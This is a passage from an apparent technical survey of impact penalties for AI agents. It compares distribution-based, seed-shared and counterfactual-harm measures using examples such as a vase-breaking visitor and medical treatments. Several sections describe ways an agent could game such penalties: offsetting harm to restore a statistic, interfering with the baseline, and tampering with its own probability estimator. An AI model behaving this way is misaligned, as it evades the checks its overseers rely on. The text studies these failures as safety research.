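R = E′[ |P(g | X, b) − P(g | ¬X, b)| ] = 0

where b is background information, P is the judgement of an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power, and E′ is the AI's own estimate of what that reasoner would conclude. An ideal reasoner with all the data from that slice might detect any AI, however little it did. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore imagine giving the reasoner a growing random sample of the data, and let R be the fraction it needs before one hypothesis makes the sample, on average, more than ten times as likely as the other does. An AI that has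 rebuilt the world leaves traces everywhere, so a tiny sample is enough. This makes R small when the impact is large, so a designer would have to use something like 1 − R as the penalty.

The standard measure of the gap between two distributions is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) · log(P(w) / Q(w))

The divergence of P from Q is infinite if Q gives zero probability to something that can happen under P. This is unavoidable here because the event "the signal got through" has probability 1 given X and 0 given ¬X. Coarse-graining can leave the signal out of the description, but the divergence is still infinite whenever an agent makes an otherwise possible outcome impossible. In the visitor's room, the vase breaks with probability 0.1 under inaction and never under Guard. The divergence of inaction from Guard is therefore infinite, while the divergence of Guard from inaction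 is only log(1/0.9), or about 0.11. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest bounded measures instead and leave open whether these would work.

A more abstract option compares only the shapes of the two distributions, for example by their variances and number of peaks. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that an AI might then produce a distribution with the right shape over worlds it has thoroughly optimised for its own goal.

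### Conditioning and intervening

All these formulas condition on the signal instead of intervening to turn the AI off. They compare worlds where the signal happened to get through with worlds where it didn't. Armstrong and Levinstein chose conditioning for simplicity, and it gives the same result as intervening as long as nothing that affects the gas also affects the variables in V by another route.

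Otherwise, the results can be far apart. Suppose that there is a storm on 10% of days, that storms flood the streets, and that the gas blocks the signal with probability 1% in a storm and 0.1% in calm weather. If the gas blocked the signal, the probability of a storm that day is

(0.1 × 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 0.53

If the signal got through, the probability that the streets flood is about 0.10. An AI that never does anything would then have an impact of 0.43, only because blocked signals and flooded streets tend to occur together. It could reduce this penalty by flooding the streets itself on calm days, so it has an incentive to interfere. If an intervention instead sets whether the AI is on or off, the streets flood with probability 0.10 either way, and an idle AI has no impact.

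Intervening doesn't solve every problem with the wire. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that people whose AI fails to start will probably try again. The baseline world would then contain an AI too, and the second AI's actions would make the first one's look ordinary.

### Elections, hurricanes and chaos

Suppose an AI makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter. Partly because the AI serves apricots instead of biscuits, the voter chooses Alice over Bob, and Alice wins by that one vote. Armstrong and Levinstein hold that the AI's impact is low, because many minor events could have swung such a close election. They think only the change that one could have predicted beforehand should count. Naiff and Goel agree, and point out that lifting a finger can disturb the weather enough to delay somebody's conception by seconds, so that a different person is born.

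If the AI doesn't know how breakfast affects the vote, the breakfast has no impact on the election when we compare distributions, because Alice's chance of winning is 50% with or without the AI. If the AI knows that apricots will win the election for Alice and biscuits will lose it, her chance changes from 0% to 100%, and the same breakfast has the largest possible impact.

*The mathematics of reduced impact help needed* uses hurricanes to show that the order of the calculation matters. Suppose that switching on the AI will shift a hurricane from one place to another, and nobody can tell which places. If we estimate the probability of each outcome with and without the AI and then subtract, the difference is almost zero, because every coast is about as likely to be hit as before. If we estimate the difference between the two futures directly, it is large, because the hurricane will certainly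 be somewhere else. Estimating the probabilities before subtracting therefore avoids the inaction that Lindner and colleagues expect in chaotic environments.

Comparing distributions relies on the probabilities staying predictable even when the details are not, which is often the case in chaotic systems. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, notes that a little uncertainty about the starting conditions can make exact prediction impossible for any intelligence, while the statistics of the motion remain predictable.

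*Low impact*, an article on the website Arbital, asks whether ignoring unpredictable effects would allow an AI to release poison as long as it doesn't know who will get hurt. The answer depends on which variables are on the list. If the poison gives each of a million people an extra one-in-a-million chance of dying, each person's risk hardly changes. But the chance that the poison kills somebody rises from zero to 63%, so the impact is counted if the list includes the number of deaths from poisoning.

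Totals alone are not enough either. *Test cases for impact regularisation methods*, a collection of scenarios for testing impact penalties, includes an AI whose task is to cool a data centre. The AI could steer hurricanes into industrial countries until those countries can no longer emit greenhouse gases. This would not change the number of hurricanes in the world, so only regional variables would reveal it.

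The more serious worry is that an agent could pursue its goals through effects that the penalty ignores. One answer in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, an online discussion among researchers, is that an agent might deliberately cause butterfly effects if they aren't penalized. But the agent can only exploit effects it can predict. If an action leaves every outcome exactly as likely as before, as far as the agent can tell, then it doesn't help with the agent's task. Once the agent can predict enough to benefit, the action changes the probabilities it assigns to outcomes, so the penalty applies.

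This reply assumes that the agent uses the same predictions for planning and for calculating its penalty. The answerer in the online discussion suggests limiting the agent's ability to model the effects of its actions, and admits that this would make the agent less useful. A compromise that limited only the model used to calculate the penalty would create the loophole the proposal was meant to close, because the agent could plan to influence an election through a series of breakfasts that its penalty model treats as irrelevant. Armstrong and Levinstein warn of a similar failure, in which the AI modifies the part of itself that estimates the probabilities in R.

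Small predictable effects can also add up. *Test cases for impact regularisation methods* questions the verdict on the apricots for this reason, since an agent that may tip many close calls can greatly influence how the world turns out. Suppose there are 100 independent elections, each with even odds, and the agent can raise one party's chance in each to 55%. The party's chance of winning more than half of them rises from 46% to about 82%. A penalty computed one election at a time registers a change of 0.05, while the total variation distance over all the results is at least 0.35. Armstrong and Levinstein's maximum registers the smallest change, because every particular sequence of 100 results remains extremely unlikely.

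### How SafeLife scores side effects

SafeLife's side-effect score compares distributions that a computer can sample. Wainwright and Eckersley let the agent finish a level at step t, run the board for another 1,000 steps without the agent, and record each state. They also restart the level without the agent, run it to step t, and record the next 1,000 states.

Each type of cell has two density maps, one for the agent's run and one for the run without it. A map gives, for each square of the grid, the share of the 1,000 boards on which that square holds that type of cell. The difference between the maps is measured by the *earth-mover distance*, the smallest total amount of work needed to turn one map into the other by moving, adding or removing density. Moving one unit of density k squares adds tanh(k/5) to the distance, which is 0.20 for one square, 0.76 for five, and close to 1 for many.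 Adding or removing a unit that has no counterpart on the other map adds 1. A pattern that has moved slightly therefore adds little to the score, while one that has vanished adds its full size.

All 1,000 boards come from a single run. Treating them as a sample of what could have happened requires the environment to be *ergodic*, meaning that the average over one long run equals the average over many separate runs. Wainwright and Eckersley argue that SafeLife is close enough to ergodic, because its patterns either settle down or grow and regrow at random in far fewer than 1,000 steps.

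If no agent acts on a board without spawners, the score is exactly zero. With spawners, two runs without an agent differ by roughly 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells, because 1,000 boards give only an approximate density. The score pools the boards before comparing, so this error shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of boards. Reducing it to 1% would take 100,000 boards.

In the visitor's room, however, the ergodic assumption fails. The vase stays as it is after the visit, so either all 1,000 recorded states show an intact vase or all of them show a broken one. Two runs in which the agent does nothing therefore have a 0.18 probability of differing completely, the same as with an independently sampled baseline. Recording more states from each run does not help, so a designer would need many separate runs. This limitation is significant because impact penalties are mainly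 supposed to prevent irreversible damage.

The densities also don't show which events occur together. Two cells that are both alive on half of the boards and both dead on the other half have the same densities as two cells that are each alive on half of the boards but never on the same one. An agent that changed one arrangement into the other would not affect the score.

Wainwright and Eckersley intended the score only for testing. Calculating it takes a full simulation, and an agent trained on it would learn to satisfy the test rather than to avoid side effects in general. They left open which baseline is best for training.

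### Attainable utility and the average outcome

Attainable utility preservation compares averages during training, since its Q-values already average over chance. *Conservative Agency* adds up the differences in Q-values between acting and the no-op over all the auxiliary rewards, then divides by the sum of the no-op's Q-values so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter.

Let W be the auxiliary value that results from acting and W′ the value that results from doing nothing, both of them random. Attainable utility uses |E[W] − E[W′]|, the difference between the averages. The alternative is E|W − W′|, the average difference. Arbital's *Low impact* considers a penalty of this second form, proportional to the expected distance between the outcomes of two policies. The difference between the averages can never be the larger of the two. Since W − W′ always lies between −|W − W′| and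 |W − W′|, its average lies between −E|W − W′| and E|W − W′|, so

|E[W] − E[W′]| ≤ E|W − W′|

This is true however one pairs the random outcomes of acting with those of doing nothing.

A penalty based on the change in an average can miss large changes in individual outcomes. Suppose a shop robot bets the $100 in the till on a fair coin, leaving the till with either $200 or nothing. If the auxiliary reward is the number of dollars in the till, its average is still 100 and the robot receives no penalty, even though the till is off by $100 in every run. The same is true of any gamble that leaves the average unchanged.

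A second auxiliary reward can reveal the gamble. If the robot gets 1 when the till holds at least $50 and 0 otherwise, the bet lowers the expected reward from 1 to 0.5. Adding more reward functions reveals more gambles. For final outcomes that the agent can no longer influence, the largest difference in expected reward across all functions with values between 0 and 1 equals the total variation distance. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest a similar measure, in which R is the greatest difference that knowing X makes to the expected value of any utility function in a large set. The thirty random reward functions that Turner and colleagues used by default can only approximate such a comparison.

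### Scoring the visitor's room

With a single vase, every measure based on the final state depends only on the probability that the vase breaks, which is 0.1 under inaction.

| Policy | Chance that the vase breaks | Penalty, comparing distributions | Penalty, comparing with a separate run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Guard | 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Swap | 0.1 | 0 | 0.18 |

Doing nothing now has the lowest possible penalty in any environment. A distance between distributions is never negative, and it is zero when the distributions are identical. Doing nothing is the baseline policy, so it produces the baseline distribution and its penalty is zero. With the task reward removed, there is therefore no incentive to interfere. This also fixes the example of the clumsy visitor who breaks the vase in 90% of runs, because smashing the vase every time now has a penalty of 0.1, while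 doing nothing has a penalty of zero.

Swap also has a penalty of zero, even though it stops the visitor every time and breaks vases that the visitor would have left standing. An agent with no task has no reason to prefer Swap to doing nothing, but an agent with a task may have one. Suppose the visitor is in the agent's way, and stopping the visitor is worth g in task reward. Doing nothing then earns 0, Guard earns g − 0.1β, and Swap earns g. The agent's best policy under the penalty is therefore to keep the visitor out and smash the vase in one run out of ten to maintain the usual rate of breakage. Without the penalty, it could have kept the visitor out and left the vase intact.

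This is a form of offsetting in which the agent restores a statistic instead of a state. *Low impact* gives a larger-scale example, in which an AI cures cancer and then acts to keep the annual number of deaths unchanged.

Attainable utility penalizes Swap if the agent carries it out in two steps. If the auxiliary reward is 1 for an intact vase, stopping the visitor adds 0.1 to the penalty, as it does under Guard. With the visitor gone, doing nothing would leave the vase intact, so breaking it one time in ten adds another 0.1 on average. The total is 0.2, twice the penalty for Guard. But if a single action locks the door and starts a machine that will smash the vase with probability 0.1, the expected reward is 0.9 with or without the action, so the penalty is zero again. The penalty therefore depends on how the designer has divided behaviour into actions.

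### Whether Swap should be free

There is a serious argument that zero is the right value for Swap. An agent has to choose before it knows how chance will turn out, so it can only choose between distributions of outcomes. A difference that doesn't show up in the distributions can't make one choice better than another.

Chen, Wang and Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Quotient Models*, prove a version of this. For each action, they take the expected pattern of future events that follows it and subtract the average pattern across all actions. The difference is positive for events the action makes more likely and negative for events it makes less likely. They show that these differences are enough to rank the actions correctly under every bounded reward function, and that no coarser description would be enough.

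Simulating the actions with the same noise makes these average differences easier to estimate without changing them. If C is the part of the outcome that the agent's choice doesn't affect, simulations with separate noise add 2·Var(C) to the variance of the estimated difference, and shared noise removes that term. In a test with a simulated two-jointed arm and a lot of irrelevant noise, a network that Chen and colleagues trained only on differences between actions picked the best of five actions 96% of the time for rewards that weren't used in training. A network of the same size trained to predict the future rather than these differences did so 26% of the time. Both did poorly with a simulated walking robot, at 31% and 30% respectively.

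On this view, an owner who cares only about having an intact vase should not mind whether the agent does nothing or follows Swap, because the chance of having one is 90% either way. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, defend the same principle for medical treatment. They consider it "dangerously misguided" to base decisions on what would have happened under the treatment a patient did not get. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) adds that when the outcome is death, policies chosen on counterfactual grounds will in general lead to more deaths.

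One reply is that the owner may care about more than the vase's final state. The theorem of Chen and colleagues allows for this, because its events include the agent's actions. Suppose the designer adds a variable for whether the agent broke the vase. Its value is "yes" in 10% of runs under Swap and never under inaction, so the total variation distance for Swap rises to 0.1, the same as for Guard. This works for one vase, but covering every kind of damage would require a general way to tell which changes the agent caused, and the penalty was supposed to provide that. Recording everything the agent does would not help, because any action would then differ from inaction with certainty. Armstrong and Levinstein excluded variables tied too closely to X for the same reason.

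Another reply is that equal totals can hide changes in individual cases. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) warns that a treatment's average effect on a group of similar patients can be misleading about any one of them, and recommends also considering the rate of harm. In 9% of runs, Swap breaks a vase that would have survived, and in another 9% it saves a vase that would have broken, so the two cancel out in the distribution.

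Anyone who knows the structural causal model can calculate those figures before the visitor arrives, so the principle that only predictable differences can guide a choice does not rule them out. Justifying a penalty of zero also requires assuming that a broken vase matters equally whether or not it would otherwise have survived. That assumption is reasonable for someone who wants as few broken vases as possible, but it does not work for defining side effects. In 9% of runs, the agent smashes a vase that would have stayed whole if the agent had done nothing, and no task required it to. Comparing distributions assigns no penalty to this, although it is a side effect by any ordinary standard.

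## Judging interference against the same run of chance

Swap can smash vases without a penalty because, in the distribution of outcomes, the vases it saves make up for the ones it breaks. To detect the broken vases, a penalty has to compare each run with what would have happened under the same chance events if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues arrived at this comparison in a different way in 2020. They had proved that their method gives an agent no reason to interfere in a deterministic environment, but the proof did not extend to random environments.

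### Keeping future tasks achievable

The method starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. Breaking a vase rules out every later task that needs the vase, such as putting flowers in it, but would hardly matter in a room that nobody will use again. Krakovna and colleagues therefore reward the agent for staying able to do tasks that it doesn't yet know about.

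Each possible future task i is to reach one particular goal state, gᵢ. Let Nᵢ(s) be the number of steps the agent needs to get there from state s by the best route. At time T, the agent receives the auxiliary reward

r_aux(s_T) = β · (1 − γ) · Σᵢ F(i) · E[γ^Nᵢ(s_T)]

Here F(i) is the probability of task i, which is the same for every goal state, and β is the weight of future tasks relative to the present one. Krakovna and colleagues interpret 1 − γ as the probability that the present task ends at each step. The expectation is the reachability of gᵢ, so the agent earns more if it can still reach many states quickly.

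On its own, this reward encourages interference. Krakovna and colleagues consider an environment with two states, where the baseline policy leads from the first to the second and there is no way back. Staying in the first state keeps both goals achievable. With γ = 0.99, the agent earns more by staying there unless the second state is at least 100 times as likely as the first to be the next goal.

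To remove this incentive, they add a *reference agent*, an imaginary copy that follows the baseline policy from the beginning. After T steps, the real agent is in state s_T and the reference agent is in s′_T. Both then set out for gᵢ. Whichever arrives first waits for the other, and the real agent collects its reward only when both are there. If N and N′ are their travel times, the value of the task becomes

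E[γ^max(N, N′)]

If the reference agent can never reach a task's goal, the real agent gets no reward for that task, however easily it could reach the goal itself. An agent that keeps the sushi from the customer therefore gains nothing from tasks that need the sushi.

In a deterministic environment, γ^max(N, N′) equals γ^N′ − max(γ^N′ − γ^N, 0). The agent can't influence the first term, and the second is the relative reachability penalty for this goal, so the two methods create the same incentives. Naiff and Goel write the same quantity as a product, γ^N′ · γ^max(N − N′, 0). The first factor gives less weight to goals that were far away to begin with, and the second shrinks as the agent causes more delay.

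Krakovna and colleagues tested the method on small grid worlds without random events. On the sushi belt, agents without a reference agent interfered in every episode, and agents with one never did. When a neural network estimated the reward, agents interfered 0.64 times per episode without a reference agent and 0.05 times with one. The exact version also avoided all side effects in three other worlds. In two of these, an agent rewarded only for being able to return to its starting state did as much damage as an agent with no auxiliary reward.

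### A definition and a short proof

Krakovna and colleagues define an incentive to interfere in three steps.

1. The *no-reward MDP* is the original environment with the task reward set to zero everywhere, so that the agent receives only the auxiliary reward.
2. The *no-reward value* of a policy π is the total it can expect there: W_π(s₀) = E[Σ γ^T · r_aux], summed over all time steps T.
3. An *interference incentive* exists if some policy π has W_π(s₀) > W_π′(s₀), where π′ is the baseline policy.

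They then prove that the method with a reference agent creates no such incentive in a deterministic environment. Whatever the agent does, max(N, N′) is at least N′. Since γ is less than 1, a longer wait means a smaller reward, so γ^max(N, N′) ≤ γ^N′. An agent that follows the baseline policy is always in the same state as the reference agent, so its N equals N′ and it receives γ^N′, the most that any policy can get. The baseline policy thus maximizes the reward for every future task at every step, so it also maximizes the weighted sum.

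The proof uses the factor 1 − γ at every step, so it assumes that the agent can't end the episode. In the full method, the factor rises to 1 in a terminal state, because the present task is certainly over. An agent that ends the episode at step T therefore receives all the remaining weight at once, multiplied by the value of the future tasks at that moment. If a customer is about to eat the sushi, the tasks that need sushi will soon be worthless, so the agent earns more by ending the episode early than by following the baseline policy. This problem would arise even without randomness, and the repair described below doesn't fix it.

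### Where the proof breaks down

In a random environment, the method draws the two agents' next states separately. Its formula for a task's value also multiplies the probability of each N by the probability of each N′, as if N and N′ were independent.

In the visitor's room, suppose a future task needs the vase intact. Without discounting, the reward is 1 if both the real agent and the reference agent can complete the task, and 0 otherwise. If the real agent does nothing, each agent's vase survives with probability 0.9, so both survive with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the real agent guards its vase, only the reference agent's vase is at risk, and the expected reward rises to 0.90. Guarding the vase therefore beats the baseline policy of doing nothing, so there is an interference incentive.

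The inequality in the proof still holds. No policy can earn more than 0.90 on average, because the reference agent's vase survives only 90% of the time. The other half of the proof fails because an agent that follows the baseline policy no longer ends up in the same state as the reference agent. It therefore earns less than the maximum. More generally, if a task stays achievable with probability p under inaction, doing nothing earns p² and protecting the task earns p. The difference, p(1 − p), is largest when p = 1/2.

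Randomness on the way to the goal causes the same problem. Suppose both agents are in the same state and must wait for a lift that arrives at a random time. If their lifts' arrival times are drawn separately, the later arrival determines the reward, so the real agent can increase its reward by making its own lift arrive immediately.

### Fixing the seed

In the appendix that introduces the visitor, Krakovna and colleagues ask for a comparison with a "specific counterfactual" instead of an average over everything that might have happened. They suggest refining the definition so that an interference incentive exists if the baseline policy is not optimal once the random seed is fixed. An auxiliary reward therefore avoids the incentive only if it makes the baseline policy optimal on every seed.

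They do not prove that their method could meet this stricter definition, but the proof for the deterministic case needs only one change. Let u contain all the random draws in a run, including the environment's noise, any coin that the baseline policy tosses, and the noise on the way to future goals. Give both agents the same u. For each fixed u, both travel times are definite numbers, and

W_π(u) = β(1 − γ) · Σ_T γ^T · Σᵢ F(i) · γ^max(N, N′)
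≤ β(1 − γ) · Σ_T γ^T · Σᵢ F(i) · γ^N′ = W_π′(u)

The last step holds because an agent that follows the baseline policy with the same noise visits the same states as the reference agent, so it takes equally long to reach each goal. Alternatively, fixing the random numbers makes the environment deterministic, so the original proof applies to each seed. *PEGASUS* (2013) uses the same conversion to make it easier to search for good policies in random environments.

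The argument doesn't depend on how the structural model turns noise into outcomes. Two models with the same transition probabilities can give Guard or Swap different scores, but no policy beats the baseline policy in either model.

The table shows the effect of sharing the noise in the visitor's room. The last two columns use the simpler deviation measures from earlier. One counts the runs where the two vases differ, and the other counts the runs where only the real agent's vase is broken.

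| Policy | Future-task reward, separate noise | Future-task reward, shared noise | Mismatches, shared noise | Losses, shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Guard | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Swap | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

Doing nothing now earns as much as guarding. Sharing the noise does not change Swap's figures, because its vase breaks when the agent's own device comes up 1, and that is independent of the visitor.

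Both deviation measures penalize Swap, unlike the comparison of distributions, and this penalty changes what an agent with a task will do. Suppose again that the visitor is in the way and that stopping the visitor is worth g. With the mismatch measure, Guard earns g − 0.10β and Swap earns g − 0.18β. With the measure that counts only losses, Guard earns g and Swap earns g − 0.09β. Under either measure, an agent that keeps the visitor out has no reason to smash the vase afterwards.

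### What the definition leaves open

Guard and doing nothing earn the same future-task reward, so the agent has no incentive either to stop the visitor or to hold back. If stopping the visitor helps with the task even slightly, the agent will do it. Krakovna and colleagues wanted the agent to avoid interfering in the 10% of runs where the visitor would break the vase, but their reward does not ensure this even with shared noise. The mismatch measure discourages interference, but it penalizes the agent for every vase it saves.

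Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised a related point with Krakovna. The definition concerns only which policy ranks highest when there is no task, not how an auxiliary reward should rank the others. Once there is a task, the agent will choose one of those others. An auxiliary reward that is always zero satisfies the definition, and so does a penalty that compares distributions and leaves Swap unpenalized. Krakovna agreed that the definition was "not the final answer".

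Fixing the seed makes the definition stricter. If the baseline policy does at least as well as every other policy on each seed, it also does at least as well on average. The reverse is not true. Suppose the agent can't stop the visitor but can try to move the vase to a safe shelf, and that it drops the vase in 20% of attempts. Suppose the auxiliary reward is 1 for an intact vase, with no reference agent. Doing nothing earns 0.9 on average and moving the vase earns 0.8, so on average there is no incentive to interfere. But in 8% of runs, the visitor would have broken the vase and the agent would have moved it safely, so moving it is better on those seeds.

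An agent that can't tell these runs apart in advance can't use this fact. But if someone installs a camera in the corridor, the agent can see whether the visitor is staggering. If it moves the vase only when the visitor is about to knock it over, the vase survives in 98% of runs. The agent now has an incentive to interfere, although neither the reward nor the visitor has changed. A reward that makes the baseline policy optimal on every seed can't create this incentive, because even an agent that knew every random outcome in advance couldn't do better than the baseline policy. This is a considerable advantage for a penalty that has to keep working as agents get better at prediction.

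### Later work on random environments

Krakovna and colleagues left the stochastic case to future work. Several later papers allow for random environments, but they do not remove the incentive.

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* treats the future-task method as roughly a special case of a game in which the designer reveals the true reward only after some time. Until then, the agent should stay able to pursue whatever that reward turns out to be. One version of the resulting formula subtracts a penalty proportional to the average value of the baseline state minus the value of the actual state. The agent's actions don't affect that average, so subtracting it doesn't change which policy is best. If an intact vase is worth 1, a broken one is worth 0, and the vase survives 90% of the time when the agent does nothing, then doing nothing has an average penalty of 0.9 − 0.9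 = 0. Guarding the vase has a penalty of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, which rewards the agent for interfering.

In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) reward an agent for the returns that others in the environment can expect after it has finished. In one version, they cap each expected return at its value in the starting state to discourage harm without encouraging help. This brings back the problem with the starting-state baseline. The vase is intact at the start, so someone who will need it later can expect a return of 0.9 if the agent does nothing and 1 if the agent guards it.

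### Sharing noise inside a simulator

Krakovna and colleagues doubted that anyone could condition on the seed outside a simulated environment, and Krakovna called the proposal "not very satisfying" for that reason. Researchers routinely do this in simulators, usually under the name *common random numbers*.

In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026), eight agents fight a simulated fire that spreads at random across a grid. The simulator can save its full state at any moment, including the state of its random number generator, and replay one step with and without a given agent's firefighting. The difference in burning is that agent's credit. Because both replays use the same random numbers and firefighting can't increase burning in this simulator, the credit is never negative, apart from rounding errors. If the replays used separate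 random numbers, the fire could by chance spread further in the one with the firefighting, and the agent would seem to have made it worse. Agents trained on the shared-noise credit had a lower average burn score (20.9%) than agents trained on a single team reward (26.6%).

The replay has to include the policies' randomness as well as the environment's. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) reports results for a robot policy that samples its actions and runs in a deterministic simulator. When only the simulator's seed was fixed, three runs had inconsistent outcomes on 39% to 60% of seeds, depending on the test. When the policy's sampling seed was fixed too, three runs had the same outcome on each of the 100 seeds. If a baseline policy made random choices and the reference agent sampled them afresh, an agent following that policy would again fall short of the maximum.

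Two runs with the same seed can still get different noise. Most programs take their random numbers from one sequence, in the order they need them. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) gives the example of a simulated epidemic with a vaccine that has no effect. The program makes one extra draw for each vaccinated person to check whether the vaccine works. This shifts the sequence, so later events, such as who meets whom and how long infections last, get different numbers than in the run without the vaccine.

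The same thing could happen in the visitor's room. Suppose the agent tosses a coin, ignores the result and stands still. If the toss uses up the random number that would have determined the visitor's behaviour, the agent meets a different visitor from the reference agent's, and its reward drops from 0.90 to 0.81. The baseline policy is still optimal, because running it twice from the same seed produces the same draws in the same order. But the scores of all other policies may again depend on chance. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) likewise finds that reusing seeds makes comparisons more precise only if the outcomes under the two alternatives are positively correlated.

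Buffalo and colleagues solve this by computing each random number from the seed and a fixed label for the event, such as "agent i infects agent j at time t". An event that occurs in both runs then gets the same number in both, whatever happened before it. Some events, such as the birth of a child to someone the vaccine saved, occur in only one run and so have no matching event in the other.

### Outside a simulator

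An agent in the real world can't rewind its surroundings, but removing the interference incentive doesn't require a full replay or knowing the random seed. The reference agent could share the real agent's outcomes for as long as the real agent follows the baseline policy, and draw fresh outcomes from a predictive model after that. If the model's probabilities are right, no policy can score higher than the baseline policy. In the visitor's room, doing nothing earns 0.90 because the reference agent shares all of the real agent's outcomes, and guarding also earns 0.90.

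This shortcut satisfies the original definition but has little practical use, because almost any task requires the agent to depart from the baseline policy. Suppose the agent has to cross the room before the visitor arrives. From then on, the reference agent has a separately drawn visitor, so the agent earns 0.81 by standing still and 0.90 by guarding, which restores the incentive to interfere. With fully shared noise, an agent that has crossed the room earns 0.90 whether it stands still or guards. To protect the visitor from an agent that has a task, the designer needs an estimate of what this particular visitor would have done.

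Learned models may be able to predict how a recorded run would have gone with a different action and the same noise. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) trains models to do this. One method uses pairs of runs with shared noise, which generally requires a simulator. The other uses ordinary recordings. It trains a model that turns noise into predictions, works backwards from an observed outcome to the noise that would have produced it, then runs the model forwards with the new action. The paper finds that such models are easier to learn than ordinary predictive models when the surroundings are harder to predict than the effects of an action, because the recording already contains most of what happened.

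This partly answers the doubt about leaving the simulator, but it requires the designer to choose a structural model. Kim and colleagues point out that several structural models can fit the same MDP. They can use any of them, because they need the predictions only to separate an action's effect from luck during training, and the average is correct whichever model they use. But the penalty for a policy such as Guard or Swap can depend on which model the designer picks.

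## Harm compared with what would otherwise have happened

A comparison within each run counts the vases that Swap breaks, but an owner who only wants as many intact vases as possible has no reason to count them. The best argument for counting them comes from medicine, where most people think it matters whether a patient died of the disease or of the treatment.

### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

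Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, consider a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, so they can't be distinguished by survival rate alone. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1. They cite no evidence for this, but the preference is easy to understand because treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

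To quantify the difference, they build a structural causal model with three independent hidden traits. Half of the patients are robust, meaning they recover without treatment. Forty per cent are resistant to treatment 1, and 20 per cent are allergic to treatment 2. Patients given treatment 1 survive if they are robust or not resistant, and those given treatment 2 survive if they are not allergic.

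| | Survive | Saved (would have died untreated) | Harmed (would have lived untreated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Treatment 2 harms the patients who are both robust and allergic, who make up 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of all patients. This assumes the two traits are independent. If every allergic patient were also robust, the share harmed would be 0.2, and if none were, it would be 0. The survival rates would be the same in each case.

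Swap has the same structure as treatment 2, with vases in place of patients.

### Measuring harm

Many philosophers hold the *counterfactual comparative account*, on which an action harms a person if that person would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it. Richens and colleagues turn this into a formula. In place of "had the agent not performed it" they put a default action ā, which may be doing nothing, giving a placebo or following a clinical guideline. The harm that action a caused, in circumstances x and with outcome y, is

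h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

The sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action might have produced. U is the utility function of the person affected, and the probability comes from abduction, action and prediction, as in Anna's case. Reversing the subtraction gives the benefit, b.

For any number z, max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z. Averaging over outcomes therefore gives

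E[U | a] − E[U | ā] = E[b | a] − E[h | a]

so the gain in expected utility over the default is the expected benefit minus the expected harm. For treatment 1 this is 0.3 − 0, and for treatment 2 it is 0.4 − 0.1. An agent that maximizes expected utility will accept any amount of extra harm as long as it comes with an equal amount of extra benefit.

To make an agent averse to harm, Richens and colleagues replace U with the *harm-penalized utility*

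V = U − λh

where λ is the *harm aversion*. A unit of harm then counts 1 + λ times as much as a unit of benefit. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so any positive λ favours treatment 1. If treatment 1 is unavailable, treatment 2 still beats no treatment, which scores 0.5, as long as λ is below 3.

An investment example shows how aversion to harm differs from aversion to risk. Alice has invested $80 in the stock market and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any factor up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that maximizes expected return multiplies by 20, so Alice loses $2,000 in a market where she would have lost $100. An assistant that penalizes variance shrinks or cancels the investment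 if the penalty is large enough, but it never makes the $10 trade, whatever the size of the penalty. A harm-averse assistant multiplies by 20 when λ is below about 11.9 and makes the $10 trade when λ is higher.

The variance penalty fails in the same way as an independently sampled baseline. It penalizes the assistant for market fluctuations, so the assistant can reduce the penalty by taking Alice out of the market. The harm formula compares her return with what she would have got in the same market, so the fluctuations cancel out for the $10 trade.

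### Why adjusting the reward is not enough

A designer who dislikes treatment 2 could subtract extra reward for deaths that follow it, without using counterfactuals. The result is a *factual objective*, a function J(a, x, y) of the action, the circumstances and the actual outcome. Richens and colleagues prove that no such objective is safe in every environment.

They call an action *strictly harmful* if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. An objective is strictly harmful if at least one policy that maximizes it sometimes takes such an action. Maximizing the survival rate is strictly harmful in the example above because it leaves the agent indifferent between the two treatments. They prove that for any factual objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes makes the objective strictly harmful, even if the agent retrains afterwards.

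The proof covers single decisions in which no unobserved factor affects both the action and the outcome. It also assumes that the person's utility depends enough on outcomes that, among the default action and at least two others, the best outcome of any action is better than the worst outcome of any other. This assumption fails only for someone with very strong views about the actions themselves, such as a patient who would rather die treated than survive untreated.

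An adjusted reward can fail if the two treatments' effects are swapped. Suppose that, after a reformulation, treatment 1 cures 80% of patients and kills 20%, while treatment 2 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest. Both survival rates are still 80%. An agent with the extra deduction for deaths after treatment 2 still chooses treatment 1, and now kills some patients who would have lived without treatment, amounting to 10% of all patients.

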